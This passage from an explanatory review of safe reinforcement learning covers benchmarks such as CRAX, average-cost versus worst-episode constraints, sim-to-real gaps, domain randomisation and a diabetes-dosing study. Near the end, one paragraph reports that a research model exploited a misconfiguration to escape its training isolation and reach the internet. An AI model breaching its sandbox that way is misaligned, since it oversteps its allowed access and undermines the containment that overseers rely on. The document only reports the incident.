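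Safety Gym became hard to use because it relied on a software package that received no updates after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym and added new robots, speed limits, more realistic camera images, tasks in which several policies control parts of one body, and a pair of robotic hands that throw and catch a ball. They also released 16 algorithms and tested them in 54 environments.

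PPO-Lagrangian, which uses the self-adjusting penalty, did well on the speed-limit tasks, where it cut cost by 98 per cent compared with ordinary PPO but earned 45 per cent less return. Navigation among hazards remained difficult. In the level 1 Goal task, the four-legged Doggo incurred no cost under PPO-Lagrangian but earned only 5 per cent of PPO's return, much the same failure as in 2019. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their suite lacks safety requirements for robots that work with people, and that its results may not carry over to complex real systems.

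GUARD, from Carnegie Mellon University, added robot arms, a drone and hazards called ghosts, which move towards the robot. It has 72 ready-made tests and eight algorithms, and its designers set the cost limit to zero. CPO, its variant PCPO and the Lagrangian methods struggled to reach that limit. GUARD also tested learned safety filters, which replace a proposed action with one they predict to be safe. One filter, based on the assumption that cost changes linearly with the action, worked well for the drone and a three-jointed arm but failed on a four-legged robot, whose movements do not fit that assumption. Most of GUARD's tasks involve moving a simulated body from place to place, and many of its hazards do nothing to a robot that enters them.

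### CRAX, the current state

Tomilin and colleagues released CRAX in June 2026, mainly to speed up simulation. It runs the simulator and the learning program together on a graphics processor, which makes training up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. On three tasks shared with Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX's top simulation speed was 25 to 180 times higher. The full set of experiments took two weeks on one processor and would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

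There are eight tasks. In Goal, Push and Circle, a robot moves around an arena with hazards or boundaries. In Velocity it must run without breaking a speed limit, in Height advance under a low ceiling, and in Pathway avoid stepping on marked patches. In Lift, a six-legged robot must walk with some of its feet off the ground, and in Reach, an arm must touch a target without crossing a hazard. Each task has three difficulty levels. In Lift, for example, the robot must keep two feet raised at level 1 and four at level 3.

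Tomilin and colleagues trained seven safe-learning methods, and PPO for comparison, for 500 million steps with ten seeds each. They called a policy safe if its average cost was below 25. A method won a task if its policy had the highest return among the safe ones.

| Method | How it treats cost | Wins (of 24) | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Safe, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
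| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts a fixed penalty | 1 | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% |
| PPOLag | Self-adjusting penalty | 2 | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| PPOPID | Self-adjusting penalty with three-term control | 1 | 100% | 50% | 88% | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Shows the policy how much cost it may still incur | 1 | 38% | 25% | 12% | 25% |
| P3O | Raises a penalty while cost is over the limit | 8 | 62% | 75% | 75% | 71% |
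| FOCOPS | Takes small policy steps that keep expected cost bounded | 6 | 75% | 88% | 88% | 83% |
| CRPO | Improves reward when within the limit, otherwise cuts cost | 3 | 75% | 62% | 38% | 58% |

No method dominated. P3O won most often but exceeded the limit in more than a quarter of the tasks. PPOLag was the most reliably safe, but it usually earned less reward than the winner.

The detailed scores show how much these totals depend on the cut-off. PPOPID was unsafe in half of the level 2 tasks, but its average cost there was never above 26.5. PPO gets the same label at level 3 of Push, where its cost was 461. In the level 1 Goal task, FOCOPS had the highest return, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was over the cut-off, so PPOLag won with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9.

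A robot that does almost nothing can also get a safe score. In Lift at level 3, five of the methods had costs below 2 and returns of 0.1 or less, while PPO's return was 15.6. P3O's return of 0.1 on this task counts as one of its eight wins. In Height and Pathway, the level 1 limits were so loose that even PPO met them, so these two tasks test speed of learning more than safety.

Most of the CRAX experiments gave the policy exact measurements of its own body and, in the arena tasks, lidar readings. Tomilin and colleagues also trained four methods, one of them PPO, on small camera images. In five of the eight tasks, none of the four learned anything useful, even at level 1. In the other three, Goal, Push and Circle, all four earned less reward than with exact measurements, and the safe-learning methods often exceeded the limit.

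The table covers only final policies. For four methods, Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far cost exceeded the limit during training at level 1. P3O, the most frequent winner, exceeded it by the most on every task except Circle. In Velocity, its cost averaged more than twice the limit during training, although its final policy was safe. A company training on real machines would have to take these violations into account. It would also struggle to run 500 million steps, which for the six-legged robot amount to about 290 days of continuous walking.

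### What an average cost hides

All these scores average cost over many episodes. Suppose each episode has 1,000 steps and each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost. An erratic policy that is unsafe at every step of one episode in 40, and safe throughout the other 39, has an average cost of 1,000 ÷ 40 = 25, which meets a limit of 25. A steady policy that is unsafe for 25 scattered steps in every episode has the same average. If an unsafe step is one where a boiler is over its permitted pressure, the steady policy may do no damage, while the erratic one may burst the boiler.

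*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares several other requirements, some of them stricter. The table applies four of them to the two policies, along with the average and a measure of the worst episodes. Here cₜ is the cost at step t and C is the total cost for the episode.

| Requirement | Formula | Erratic policy | Steady policy |
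|---|---|---|---|
| Average total | E[C] ≤ 25 | 25, passes | 25, passes |
| Average at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ 0.025 for every t | 0.025, passes | 0.025, passes |
| Chance constraint | P(any unsafe step) ≤ 0.05 | 0.025, passes | 1, fails |
| Conditional value at risk | CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ 25 | 250, fails | 25, passes |
| Total in every episode | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | Fails | Passes |
| Limit at every step | P(cₜ = 0) = 1 for every t | Fails | Fails |

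A per-step limit helps only if it applies to every episode. If it applies only to the average over episodes, the erratic policy still meets it, because at any given step only one episode in 40 is unsafe.

A *chance constraint* limits the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode, however long the unsafe behaviour lasts. The erratic policy therefore satisfies the constraint at a tolerance of 5 per cent while the steady one does not, and neither would satisfy it at 1 per cent.

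*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst episodes. For the worst fraction α it is

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1,

where F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. With α = 0.1, the worst tenth of 40 episodes is four episodes. For the erratic policy, one of these costs 1,000 and three cost nothing, which gives an average of 250, ten times the limit.

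A limit on the average implies a chance constraint, but a very weak one. The probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. To guarantee through this bound that at most one episode in 20 contains an unsafe step, a designer would have to lower the cost limit from 25 to 0.05. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that a suitable limit on average cost can imply a chance constraint but is not equivalent to one.

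The erratic policy is an invented extreme, but training for the best average can also produce uneven results. In a small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), one action earns a point and does one unit of damage, and the other ends the episode. If damage may never exceed 5 units, the best policy takes the harmful action exactly five times. If only the average must stay within 5, an optimal policy takes the harmful action with probability 5/6 each time, and does more than 10 units of damage in about 13 per cent of episodes.

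Averages remain popular because expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so a program can subtract the cost from the return and use ordinary reinforcement learning, as Lagrangian methods do. Chance constraints do not have this form, and most researchers replace them with approximations. CVaR is hard to learn from because only the worst episodes count. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) note in *BCPPO* that the estimates get noisier as the fraction of episodes used shrinks.

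Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured the cost of policies' worst episodes on Safety-Gymnasium. They trained five standard algorithms on navigation tasks, ran each final policy for 100 episodes and averaged the ten highest episode costs. They call a policy tail-safe if that average is at most 25. None of the reported results was tail-safe, and the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In the level 1 Goal task, CPO's average cost over all episodes was 19, which would pass the usual test of average cost, but the average over its worst tenth was 139. Its return was also low, at 2.9 compared with about 25 for three of the other algorithms.

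Stricter training did not make the worst episodes safe in navigation tasks. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter methods, some of which penalised bad episodes directly. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero, while the worst tenth of episodes in the Goal task still had a safety cost of more than about 130. But in speed-limit tasks, several methods found policies that earned high returns and were safe even in their worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that training can control the worst episodes only where a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive.

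They trained for a million steps, compared with 10 million for Safety Gym's simpler robots and 500 million for CRAX, so longer training might reduce the tails. Most of their results also rest on three seeds. But the gap between 19 and 139 is wide, and anyone who records the cost of each test episode can compute both numbers from those records.

### How far to trust a ranking

Even a well-chosen measure is useful only if repeating the experiment would give a similar answer. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) tested this for ordinary reinforcement learning in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*. They ran eight algorithms on 14 classic tasks, about 334,000 times for each pair, and treated the results as the true values. They then drew small samples from these runs to stand in for published experiments, and checked how often the samples' 95 per cent confidence intervals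 missed the true values. When tasks were weighted equally, as is usual, the intervals became trustworthy only at around 100 seeds, whereas highly cited papers often use one, three or five.

Tomilin and colleagues did a similar check with 20 seeds on the level 1 tasks in CRAX. They expressed the uncertainty of a score as half the width of its confidence interval, relative to the average score:

| Seeds | Typical uncertainty |
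|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | about 5% on the easiest tasks, 30% on the hardest |

A narrow interval from a few runs is weak evidence of a reliable score. In Reach and Push, three seeds gave narrower intervals than 20 seeds did, because the first three runs had similar scores by chance. Jordan and colleagues measured this problem.

In the main CRAX experiment, PPOSauté earned an average reward of 177 in level 1 Reach over ten seeds. In a separate CRAX experiment with the same listed settings and number of steps, it earned 25 over three seeds. Tomilin and colleagues do not discuss the difference.

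Settings can also determine how algorithms rank. Most of CRAX's settings came from software tuned for running without safety limits. One of them, PPO's clip, restricts how far a single update can change the policy. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, the returns of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O in level 1 Push rose to about 81, from between 25 and 34, with costs still close to 25. FOCOPS does not use this setting and scored about 50 in the same experiment. Adjusting one of its own settings raised its return to 71 in a longer run. Three of FOCOPS's six wins are in Push, and at least the level 1 win appears to depend on a poor choice of clip for the other algorithms.

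Results can differ just as much between two implementations of the same algorithm, enough to change whether it looks safe or effective. Ji and colleagues compared their implementations with earlier ones. On a humanoid robot with a speed limit, their TRPO-Lagrangian achieved 72 per cent of PPO's return, but at 2.38 times the cost limit. OpenAI's version stayed at a hundredth of the limit but achieved only 5 per cent of PPO's return. Another version achieved 71 per cent at 0.79 times the limit.

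The way a benchmark scales its scores can make algorithms appear to improve when they haven't. GUARD divides each algorithm's cost by that of TRPO, which ignores safety. Most algorithms had lower cost scores with ghosts, which chase the agent, than with fixed hazards, and *GUARD* interprets this as resilience. But TRPO's own cost was considerably higher with ghosts, so the other algorithms' scores could fall even if they were no safer.

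Costs also give little information about severity. In Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks, a step costs 1 whether the robot is slightly or far over the limit. CRAX improves on this in some tasks, for example by assigning a higher cost when a foot lands deeper inside a forbidden patch. However, it uses the same cost limit of 25 for Reach episodes of 200 steps and Velocity episodes of 2,000, so the permitted average cost per step is ten times higher in Reach. Hou and colleagues wrote their own cost function for Safety-Gymnasium's tasks to study rare, severe events by occasionally adding a large cost. They describe it as a controlled stress test, and its threshold has no consistent physical meaning across robots.

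Like Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX train and test agents on layouts drawn from the same random process, so their standard scores don't measure how an agent behaves when a hazard has an unfamiliar shape or a motor is worn. safe-control-gym can introduce such changes, but only in much simpler systems.

Critics have also asked what the benchmark tasks represent. *Can we hop in general?* (2024), a study of a popular simulated one-legged robot, argues that researchers need to establish this before deciding which benchmarks are relevant. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, object that most safe-learning benchmarks cover robotics and offer little evidence about energy systems, manufacturing or supply chains. Decisions in these fields often combine continuous settings with yes-or-no choices, such as whether to start a machine. The team built nine such tasks and found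 that current algorithms handled some but showed fundamental limitations on others.

### What shared tests made possible

In these benchmarks' defense, most of the criticism above depends on them. Tetteh and Fleming could examine the worst episodes of five algorithms because the tasks, the cost limit and working code for rival methods were already public. Tomilin and colleagues could show that one setting reverses a ranking because their simulator made hundreds of extra training runs practical.

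Testing methods on shared benchmarks has also corrected claims that looked sound in the methods' own papers. Tests in Safety Gym corrected early results for CPO, and GUARD produced a similar finding with different robots, so the Safety Gym finding is less likely to be an accident of one benchmark.

*Saute RL* (2022) aims to keep total cost within the limit in every episode, which is much stricter than keeping the average within it. The method gives the policy its remaining cost allowance as an input and penalises it once the allowance runs out. The proof assumes an infinite penalty, but training has to use a finite one. In the more recent CRAX benchmark, the PPO version of this method met even the weaker limit on average cost in only a quarter of the tasks. In the level 1 Goal task, a penalty of 1 produced a return of 35 with a cost of 94, while a penalty of 20 reduced the cost to 12 but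 made the return negative. None of the settings that Tomilin and colleagues tried produced a policy that was both safe and useful in that task, although the method ranked first in level 1 Reach.

Failures of this kind are more informative than successes, because the test is easy. If a method cannot keep to a generous limit in a simulator, with exact measurements and millions of attempts, engineers have good reason not to try it on a real machine. Jordan and colleagues add that a benchmark can show that an algorithm worked but not why. To find the cause, they recommend small, controlled experiments, which also take much less computation than running every algorithm on every task 100 times.

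A shared benchmark also lets researchers compare different approaches to safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) used Safety-Gymnasium to compare constrained reinforcement learning with ordinary reinforcement learning behind a safety filter. The filter greatly reduced or eliminated safety violations during training, and the resulting policies performed as well as or better than those from the constrained methods.

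## Why policies trained in simulation fail on the real system

The benchmarks in the previous section test a policy in the same simulator it was trained in. A good safety score there is weak evidence that the policy will be safe on a real machine, because no simulator matches the machine exactly.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two ideas that are easy to confuse. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulator and the real system. The *performance gap* is the effect of that difference on the return of a particular policy:

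|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|.

The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss of performance or safety when a policy moves from the simulator to the real system. For safety, the useful measure is the increase in average cost. If a policy has an average cost of 20 in the simulator and the limit is 25, it will meet the limit on the real system only if real conditions add no more than 5. The gap can be small even when the simulator is inaccurate. For example, a policy that walks well on both ice and gravel can still work when the simulator gets the floor's friction wrong.

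The sim-to-real gap is one result of distribution shift, which can also occur between two patients or as a pump wears over the years. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers particle accelerator control, notes that a real accelerator drifts with temperature, radiation damage and the settling of its parts, while the simulator stays the same. A policy that works at installation may therefore fail later.

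### Where a control step can go wrong

A four-legged robot crossing a warehouse reads its sensors, computes an action and sends commands to its motors many times a second. The simulator has to imitate every part of this loop.

Sensor readings contain errors, which simulators often imitate by adding random noise of a fixed size. Real errors depend on temperature, movement, lighting and the surface in view, and they can persist from one reading to the next. A policy can average out independent noise over several readings, but averaging does not help when a depth camera keeps missing the same glass door.

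Some important quantities never reach the policy. A simulator has exact values for floor friction and contact forces, and designers often use such values to calculate the reward or end an episode. The real robot may be unable to measure them, so two situations that require different actions can look identical to the policy.

Commands also take time to have an effect. Most simulators treat a motor as if it produced the requested force at once, but real motors lag, gears have slack, and the manufacturer's software may filter the command. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from power grids. A policy that has not learned how long real circuit breakers take to respond might switch several in quick succession and cause a short circuit, which could start a fire or black out the system.

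How a robot moves in response to a motor command depends on masses, friction and stiffness that engineers know only roughly. A battery's voltage also drops under load and with age, so the same command produces less force. Other errors come from the simulator's equations, which usually treat the robot's parts as perfectly rigid. Adjusting the mass or friction cannot make a rigid foot behave like a soft one.

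People are even harder to simulate. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulated people are typically simple agents with preset movements and basic reactions, and a policy may depend on those reactions. If simulated warehouse workers always step aside, nothing in training teaches the robot to stop for them.

Small errors in the simulator matter because each action affects the policy's next input. If the real robot has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance at each step of behaving differently from the simulated one, the chance of at least one such difference over 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The robot may then be in a position that never came up in training, where its next action may be worse.

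Training also makes simulator errors more harmful, because it searches for whatever earns the most reward. If a simulator overrates some behaviours and underrates others, the highest-scoring one is likely to be overrated. For example, in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to simulate a two-legged robot by predicting its movements. When the network had learned from only one policy's data, it predicted steady walking for another policy that collapsed immediately in a conventional simulator.

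Dai and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting more varied data and by penalising the policy for entering states where several versions of the network disagreed. In a simulated test on a slippery floor, the policy succeeded in 94 per cent of runs, compared with 78 per cent without the penalty. Success fell to 13 per cent when they lengthened the imagined runs used for training from 100 steps to 1,000, which gave prediction errors more time to build up.

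### The 2021 experiments

In 2021, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measured the effect of most of the nine obstacles they had listed earlier. They used four simulated tasks: swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, and making a two-legged robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. They trained two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds.

The difficulties were first added one at a time. Performance fell quickly when observations or actions arrived late. Late rewards did much less harm, causing a large drop on most tasks only when the delay approached 100 steps. Sensors that froze at an old value or dropped out also reduced performance, and brief dropouts did more damage than brief freezes. Adding meaningless inputs to the sensor readings made little difference.

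They then combined mild versions of the difficulties. In the "easy" combination, observations and actions were delayed by three steps and rewards by ten. Sensor readings and actions contained some noise, a sensor had a 1 per cent chance of freezing or dropping out for a step, and one physical property, such as the length of a leg, varied slightly between episodes. Each of these alone left performance close to its best. The table gives D4PG's average return, where a nearly perfect episode earns about 1,000.

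| Task | No difficulties | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged robot | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

In the easy combination, the two-legged walker's return fell by about half and the humanoid's by almost nine tenths. The medium combination doubled the delays to six steps and tripled the noise, and the walker's return fell by 92 per cent. DMPO did no better overall, and its return on the humanoid fell from 788 to 1.3 in the easy combination.

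These figures are of historical interest, since neither algorithm had a special way to handle the difficulties. The policies were trained with the difficulties present, so the performance losses show how much harder learning became and do not directly measure a sim-to-real gap. In a separate test closer to deployment, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG policies under normal conditions, then changed physical properties such as joint damping, friction and limb length. In many cases the policy failed completely.

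### Measurements on hardware

Zhou and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and the real system on a physical setup where failure does no harm. Their agent plays Atari games by watching a computer screen through a camera and sending keystrokes through an emulated keyboard. Apart from two computers, the equipment costs less than 400 dollars.

When Zhou and colleagues moved an agent trained in simulation to this equipment, its score fell by 11.6 times the human-level score. A drop this large is possible because game-playing agents can score many times more than people in simulation. The game was still playable on the equipment, since an agent that learned directly on it reached about 49 per cent of human level after 10 million steps. The policy trained in simulation failed because it now had to deal with a camera, a keyboard and real timing.

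The gap between simulation and reality can be much smaller when engineers build the simulator around the place where the robot will work. SplatSim (Qureshi et al., 2025), for example, creates its simulated camera images from reconstructions of real scenes. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that policies trained this way succeeded in 86 per cent of real trials, compared with 97.5 per cent for policies trained on real data. This is a good research result, but the policies trained in simulation still failed about once in seven attempts, compared with once in 40 for those trained on real data.

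A simulator can also rank policies correctly while overestimating how often they all succeed. Suppose three policies succeed in 95, 90 and 80 per cent of simulated trials, but in 75, 70 and 60 per cent of real ones. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, so an engineer could use the simulated scores to choose the best policy. The same scores would mislead an engineer who had to show that failures were rare, because the best policy fails in 25 per cent of real trials rather than 5 per cent.

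An easy way to check a simulator is to replay actions recorded on the real system and compare the simulated movements with the real ones. This tests the simulator only in situations the recordings cover, and a new policy may encounter others.

### Eight safe-learning algorithms and unfamiliar patients

The experiments above measured performance, but Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) studied whether a policy that learned to treat one patient safely would also be safe for others, in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their policies recommend meals and insulin doses to simulated people with diabetes. Too much insulin can push blood glucose dangerously low within hours, while too little leaves it high.

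The simulator uses established equations for how the body handles glucose and insulin. It covers type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump and type 2 without one. For each, it simulates ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults, who differ in weight, insulin sensitivity, digestion speed and other properties. The policy cannot observe most of these differences directly. Every five minutes it receives 14 numbers, including a noisy glucose reading, the insulin still active in the body and the time since the last meal.

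For each diabetes type and age group, Kwon and colleagues trained each of eight safe-learning algorithms on a single patient, then tested its policy on the other nine without further training. They ran each of the 72 combinations of algorithm, diabetes type and age group with three random seeds. Training episodes lasted one simulated day and tests lasted seven.

The main measure was *time in range*, the percentage of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The first two numeric columns below show time in range for the training patients and the unseen patients, averaged over all groups. The other columns show how many percentage points a test-time safety filter added for unseen patients.

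| Algorithm | Training patients | Unseen patients | Filter gain, type 1 | Filter gain, type 2 with pump | Filter gain, type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3 | 75.2 | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8 | 74.4 | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
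| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 points on unseen patients. With CPO, this meant patients spent about two and a half more hours a day outside the healthy glucose range. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, showed no loss because it had never learned to control glucose.

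Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80 per cent and a clinical risk score below 5 as examples of the safety requirements. On average, the other seven algorithms met both requirements on their training patients, but none met either on unseen patients.

The filter forecasts a patient's glucose up to two hours ahead for the insulin doses the policy is most likely to recommend, combined with each possible meal size. If a forecast goes too low or too high, the filter makes that recommendation much less likely. The forecasting model adjusts to each patient from recent readings, while the policy stays frozen. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the filter makes the policy more likely to recommend a snack and less likely to recommend insulin.

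The study's headline result is a gain of 13 to 14 points for strong algorithms such as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. As the table shows, these gains came from patients with type 2 diabetes who used a pump. The same two algorithms gained 4 to 8 points in the other groups. For patients without a pump, PPO-Lagrangian with the filter improved time in range but also produced larger swings in glucose.

A simpler filter with fixed rules often worsened glucose control. It responded to high glucose with a large dose of insulin, which drove glucose too low, and then recommended food, which drove it back up. But it could do better than the forecasting filter when the underlying policy was as poor as PCPO's, because the forecasting filter mostly chooses among the policy's own suggestions.

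Kwon and colleagues also prove that an action the filter permits will keep glucose above 70 with high probability, provided the forecast seldom overestimates glucose by more than a set margin. They use a margin of 10 mg/dL, about twice the model's typical error in their main accuracy test. In another test, on unseen patients, the average error ranged from 8 to 30 mg/dL and was above 10 in five of the nine groups. It was largest for children with type 1 diabetes. The filter can still help these patients, as the gains show, but there is little reason to think the proof's condition holds for them.

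A simulator suits this kind of experiment because it would be unethical to test unsafe policies on real people. It also lets researchers test the same patients with and without the filter. The unseen patients are modeled with the same equations as the training patients and differ only in their physical properties, so the policies failed under a fairly modest shift. This is good evidence that meeting a safety limit in training does not ensure safety elsewhere.

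Kwon and colleagues' experiment is much weaker evidence about how well the filter would protect real people. The forecasting model was trained and tested on the same simulator, and the virtual patients accepted every recommendation the filter permitted. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals or acute stress could make the forecasts wrong. The size of the gap also depends on training each policy on one patient, which they did to represent a shortage of patient data. A developer with a simulator could train on many virtual patients, which is the idea behind the most common remedy for the sim-to-real gap.

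### Domain randomisation

*Domain randomisation* trains a policy in many versions of the simulator, in the hope that the real system will resemble one of them. Let ξ stand for the uncertain properties, such as friction and mass, and p(ξ) for the distribution from which the designer draws them. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average return over all the versions:

maximise E_{ξ∼p} [ J_r(π, ξ) ].

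The procedure has five steps:

1. List the properties that may differ between the simulator and the real system, and choose a range for each.
2. At the start of each simulated episode, draw a value for every property from its range.
3. Run the policy in many copies of the simulator, each with its own values.
4. Update the policy to increase the average return over all the copies, and repeat from step 2.
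5. Install the frozen policy on the real system.

In Dai and colleagues' standard setting for the two-legged robot, for example, the extra load varies between −1 and 3 kilograms and the friction coefficient between 0.4 and 1.2. The values change between episodes, so one episode might combine a load of 2 kilograms with a friction coefficient of 0.5. The policy does not receive these values on the real robot, so it has to either find a way of walking that works for all of them or infer the conditions from the robot's recent movements.

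The average in step 4 can hide unsafe behavior. Suppose a policy has a cost of 200 per episode in a tenth of the simulator versions and 0 in the rest. Its average cost is 20, which meets a limit of 25. But a real robot has only one set of physical properties at a time. If they match the bad tenth, the robot will incur a cost of 200 in every episode until its properties or its policy change. Some methods therefore train for the worst simulator versions, using the same conditional value at risk that measures a policy's worst episodes. He and Xu consider this caution worthwhile when the real conditions are unknown and failure would be serious, but otherwise think it sacrifices performance needlessly.

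### Why it works well for walking robots

Legged locomotion has been one of the method's main successes, and walking robots are now commercial products. Much of the difference between a simulated robot and a real one can be described with numbers. *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) varies the simulated robot's mass, centre of mass, foot size and joint friction, as well as gravity, ground friction, motor strength and delays. It also adds sensor noise, delays the robot's terrain measurements by up to 60 milliseconds, and randomly pushes the robot.

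Walking policies can also rely largely on joint angles and body movement, which are easier to simulate than camera images. The simulations are fast enough to cover many combinations of conditions. He and Xu describe 2022 work in which Rudin and colleagues simulated thousands of robots at once and trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty. The policies then worked on the real robot.

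Randomisation alone was not enough, even here. In 2018, Tan and colleagues found that they had to improve their model of a four-legged robot's motors before randomising the remaining uncertainty. A year later, Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the usual motor equations with a neural network trained on data from real motors. Policies trained with it worked on the real robot without further learning, and could get the robot up after a fall. Motors are still a problem. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes training a four-legged robot in 4,096 parallel simulations, with friction, mass and other properties varied by 5 to 20 per cent. Transfer to the real robot was difficult until the simulation included a learned motor model.

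Other tasks depend on physics that is harder to reduce to a list. He and Xu expect randomisation to work less reliably for touch than for vision because simulators model the fine details of contact poorly, but they know of no controlled study that tests this.

### Variation that the designers did not expect

Randomisation prepares a policy for the differences its designer chose to include. For example, *VLK* (2026) tested a simulated humanoid that walks using camera images under changed lighting and camera position. A policy trained without visual randomisation succeeded in 41 per cent of trials. Varying the lighting in training raised this to 87 per cent, and varying the camera as well raised it to 90. These are large gains, but the test changed the same two things that training had varied.

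Designers often discover what a simulation is missing only when the real robot moves badly. *HuMBLE* (2026), another method for training humanoids, already randomised masses, joint friction and other properties. When the final policy first ran on a real robot, the ankles were too stiff, so the developers added rough ground to the simulation. This is a reasonable way to work in a laboratory, but designers cannot use a power grid or a hospital patient to find out what a simulation is missing.

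Varying conditions in simulation can prepare a policy for some changes that nobody specifically anticipated. A policy trained with weak motors may cope with an ageing battery, since both reduce the available force. But this training does not protect the policy against an unexpected change whose effects resemble nothing it encountered in simulation.

Making every range very wide does not fully solve the problem either, as Dai and colleagues found when they tested their two-legged robot under two extreme conditions. The robot carried 15 kilograms, about 80 per cent of its own weight, in one test and walked on a slippery floor in the other. Both conditions fell within the wide ranges but outside the standard ones. The table gives success rates from a second simulator, which stood in for the real world.

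| Training method | Heavy load | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ranges | 3% | 54% |
| Wide ranges | 0% | 0% |
| Wide ranges, with conditions inferred from recent movement | 70% | 95% |
| Simulator fitted to data from the new conditions | 96% | 0% |
| Learned model adapted to data from the new conditions | 97% | 99% |

The policy scored zeros with wide ranges because Dai and colleagues counted its deep crouch as failure. The crouch kept the robot stable across all the conditions, but the task was to walk upright. An operator who cared only about falls might have preferred the crouch. The fitted simulator failed on the slippery floor because the fitting procedure estimated the friction coefficient at 0.89, when the true value was 0.25.

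Dai and colleagues then compared two of the methods on the real robot, with five trials in each condition. The policy trained with standard ranges failed every time. The adapted policy succeeded in four of the five trials with the heavy load and in all five on an oiled plastic sheet. This is a clear improvement, but five successes out of five are weak evidence of reliability, because a policy that succeeds only 55 per cent of the time would produce that result in about one in 20 sets of five trials.

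The evidence for transfer methods in general has a similar weakness. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers on robot learning, including many that did not involve simulators. Only 15 claims came with both a comparison that isolated the method's effect and a measure of how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication of any of them. They also note that designers still choose randomisation ranges largely by trial and error.

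The adapted policy needed about half an hour of data from the real robot in each new condition. Dai and colleagues collected it by running 20 different policies on the loaded robot and on the oiled floor, where their standard policy had failed every trial. They name safer data collection as the next problem to solve.

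## Learning on the real system without causing harm

Learning on the real system avoids a simulator's errors, but a bad trial can break a machine or hurt someone.

### The forecast of 2019

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym because they expected training to move to real systems wherever simulators were not good enough. Their examples included programs that answer questions about medical emergencies, as well as physical machines.

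Robotics has mostly not made this shift, and engineers still train most walking controllers in simulation. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as still largely limited to settings that people can simulate accurately or for which they have good demonstrations. It attributes this to the number of trials that learning takes and the danger of each trial. The cooling plants described earlier are one exception, because their controller learned from each day's operation.

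The forecast was more accurate for language-model agents. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning on tasks such as repairing software, and the agents use real programs and tools. A copy of a program usually behaves just like the original, so the sim-to-real gap is much smaller than in robotics. But the copy has to stay isolated, or the agent's trials can reach other people's systems.

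This isolation failed at OpenAI in 2026, when a research model exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story published by KSL, reports that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October with more safeguards and no internet access for frontier models. Harm during learning had become a practical problem, as the forecast implied, but OpenAI responded by moving training further from the live world.

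### Why trial and error keeps producing errors

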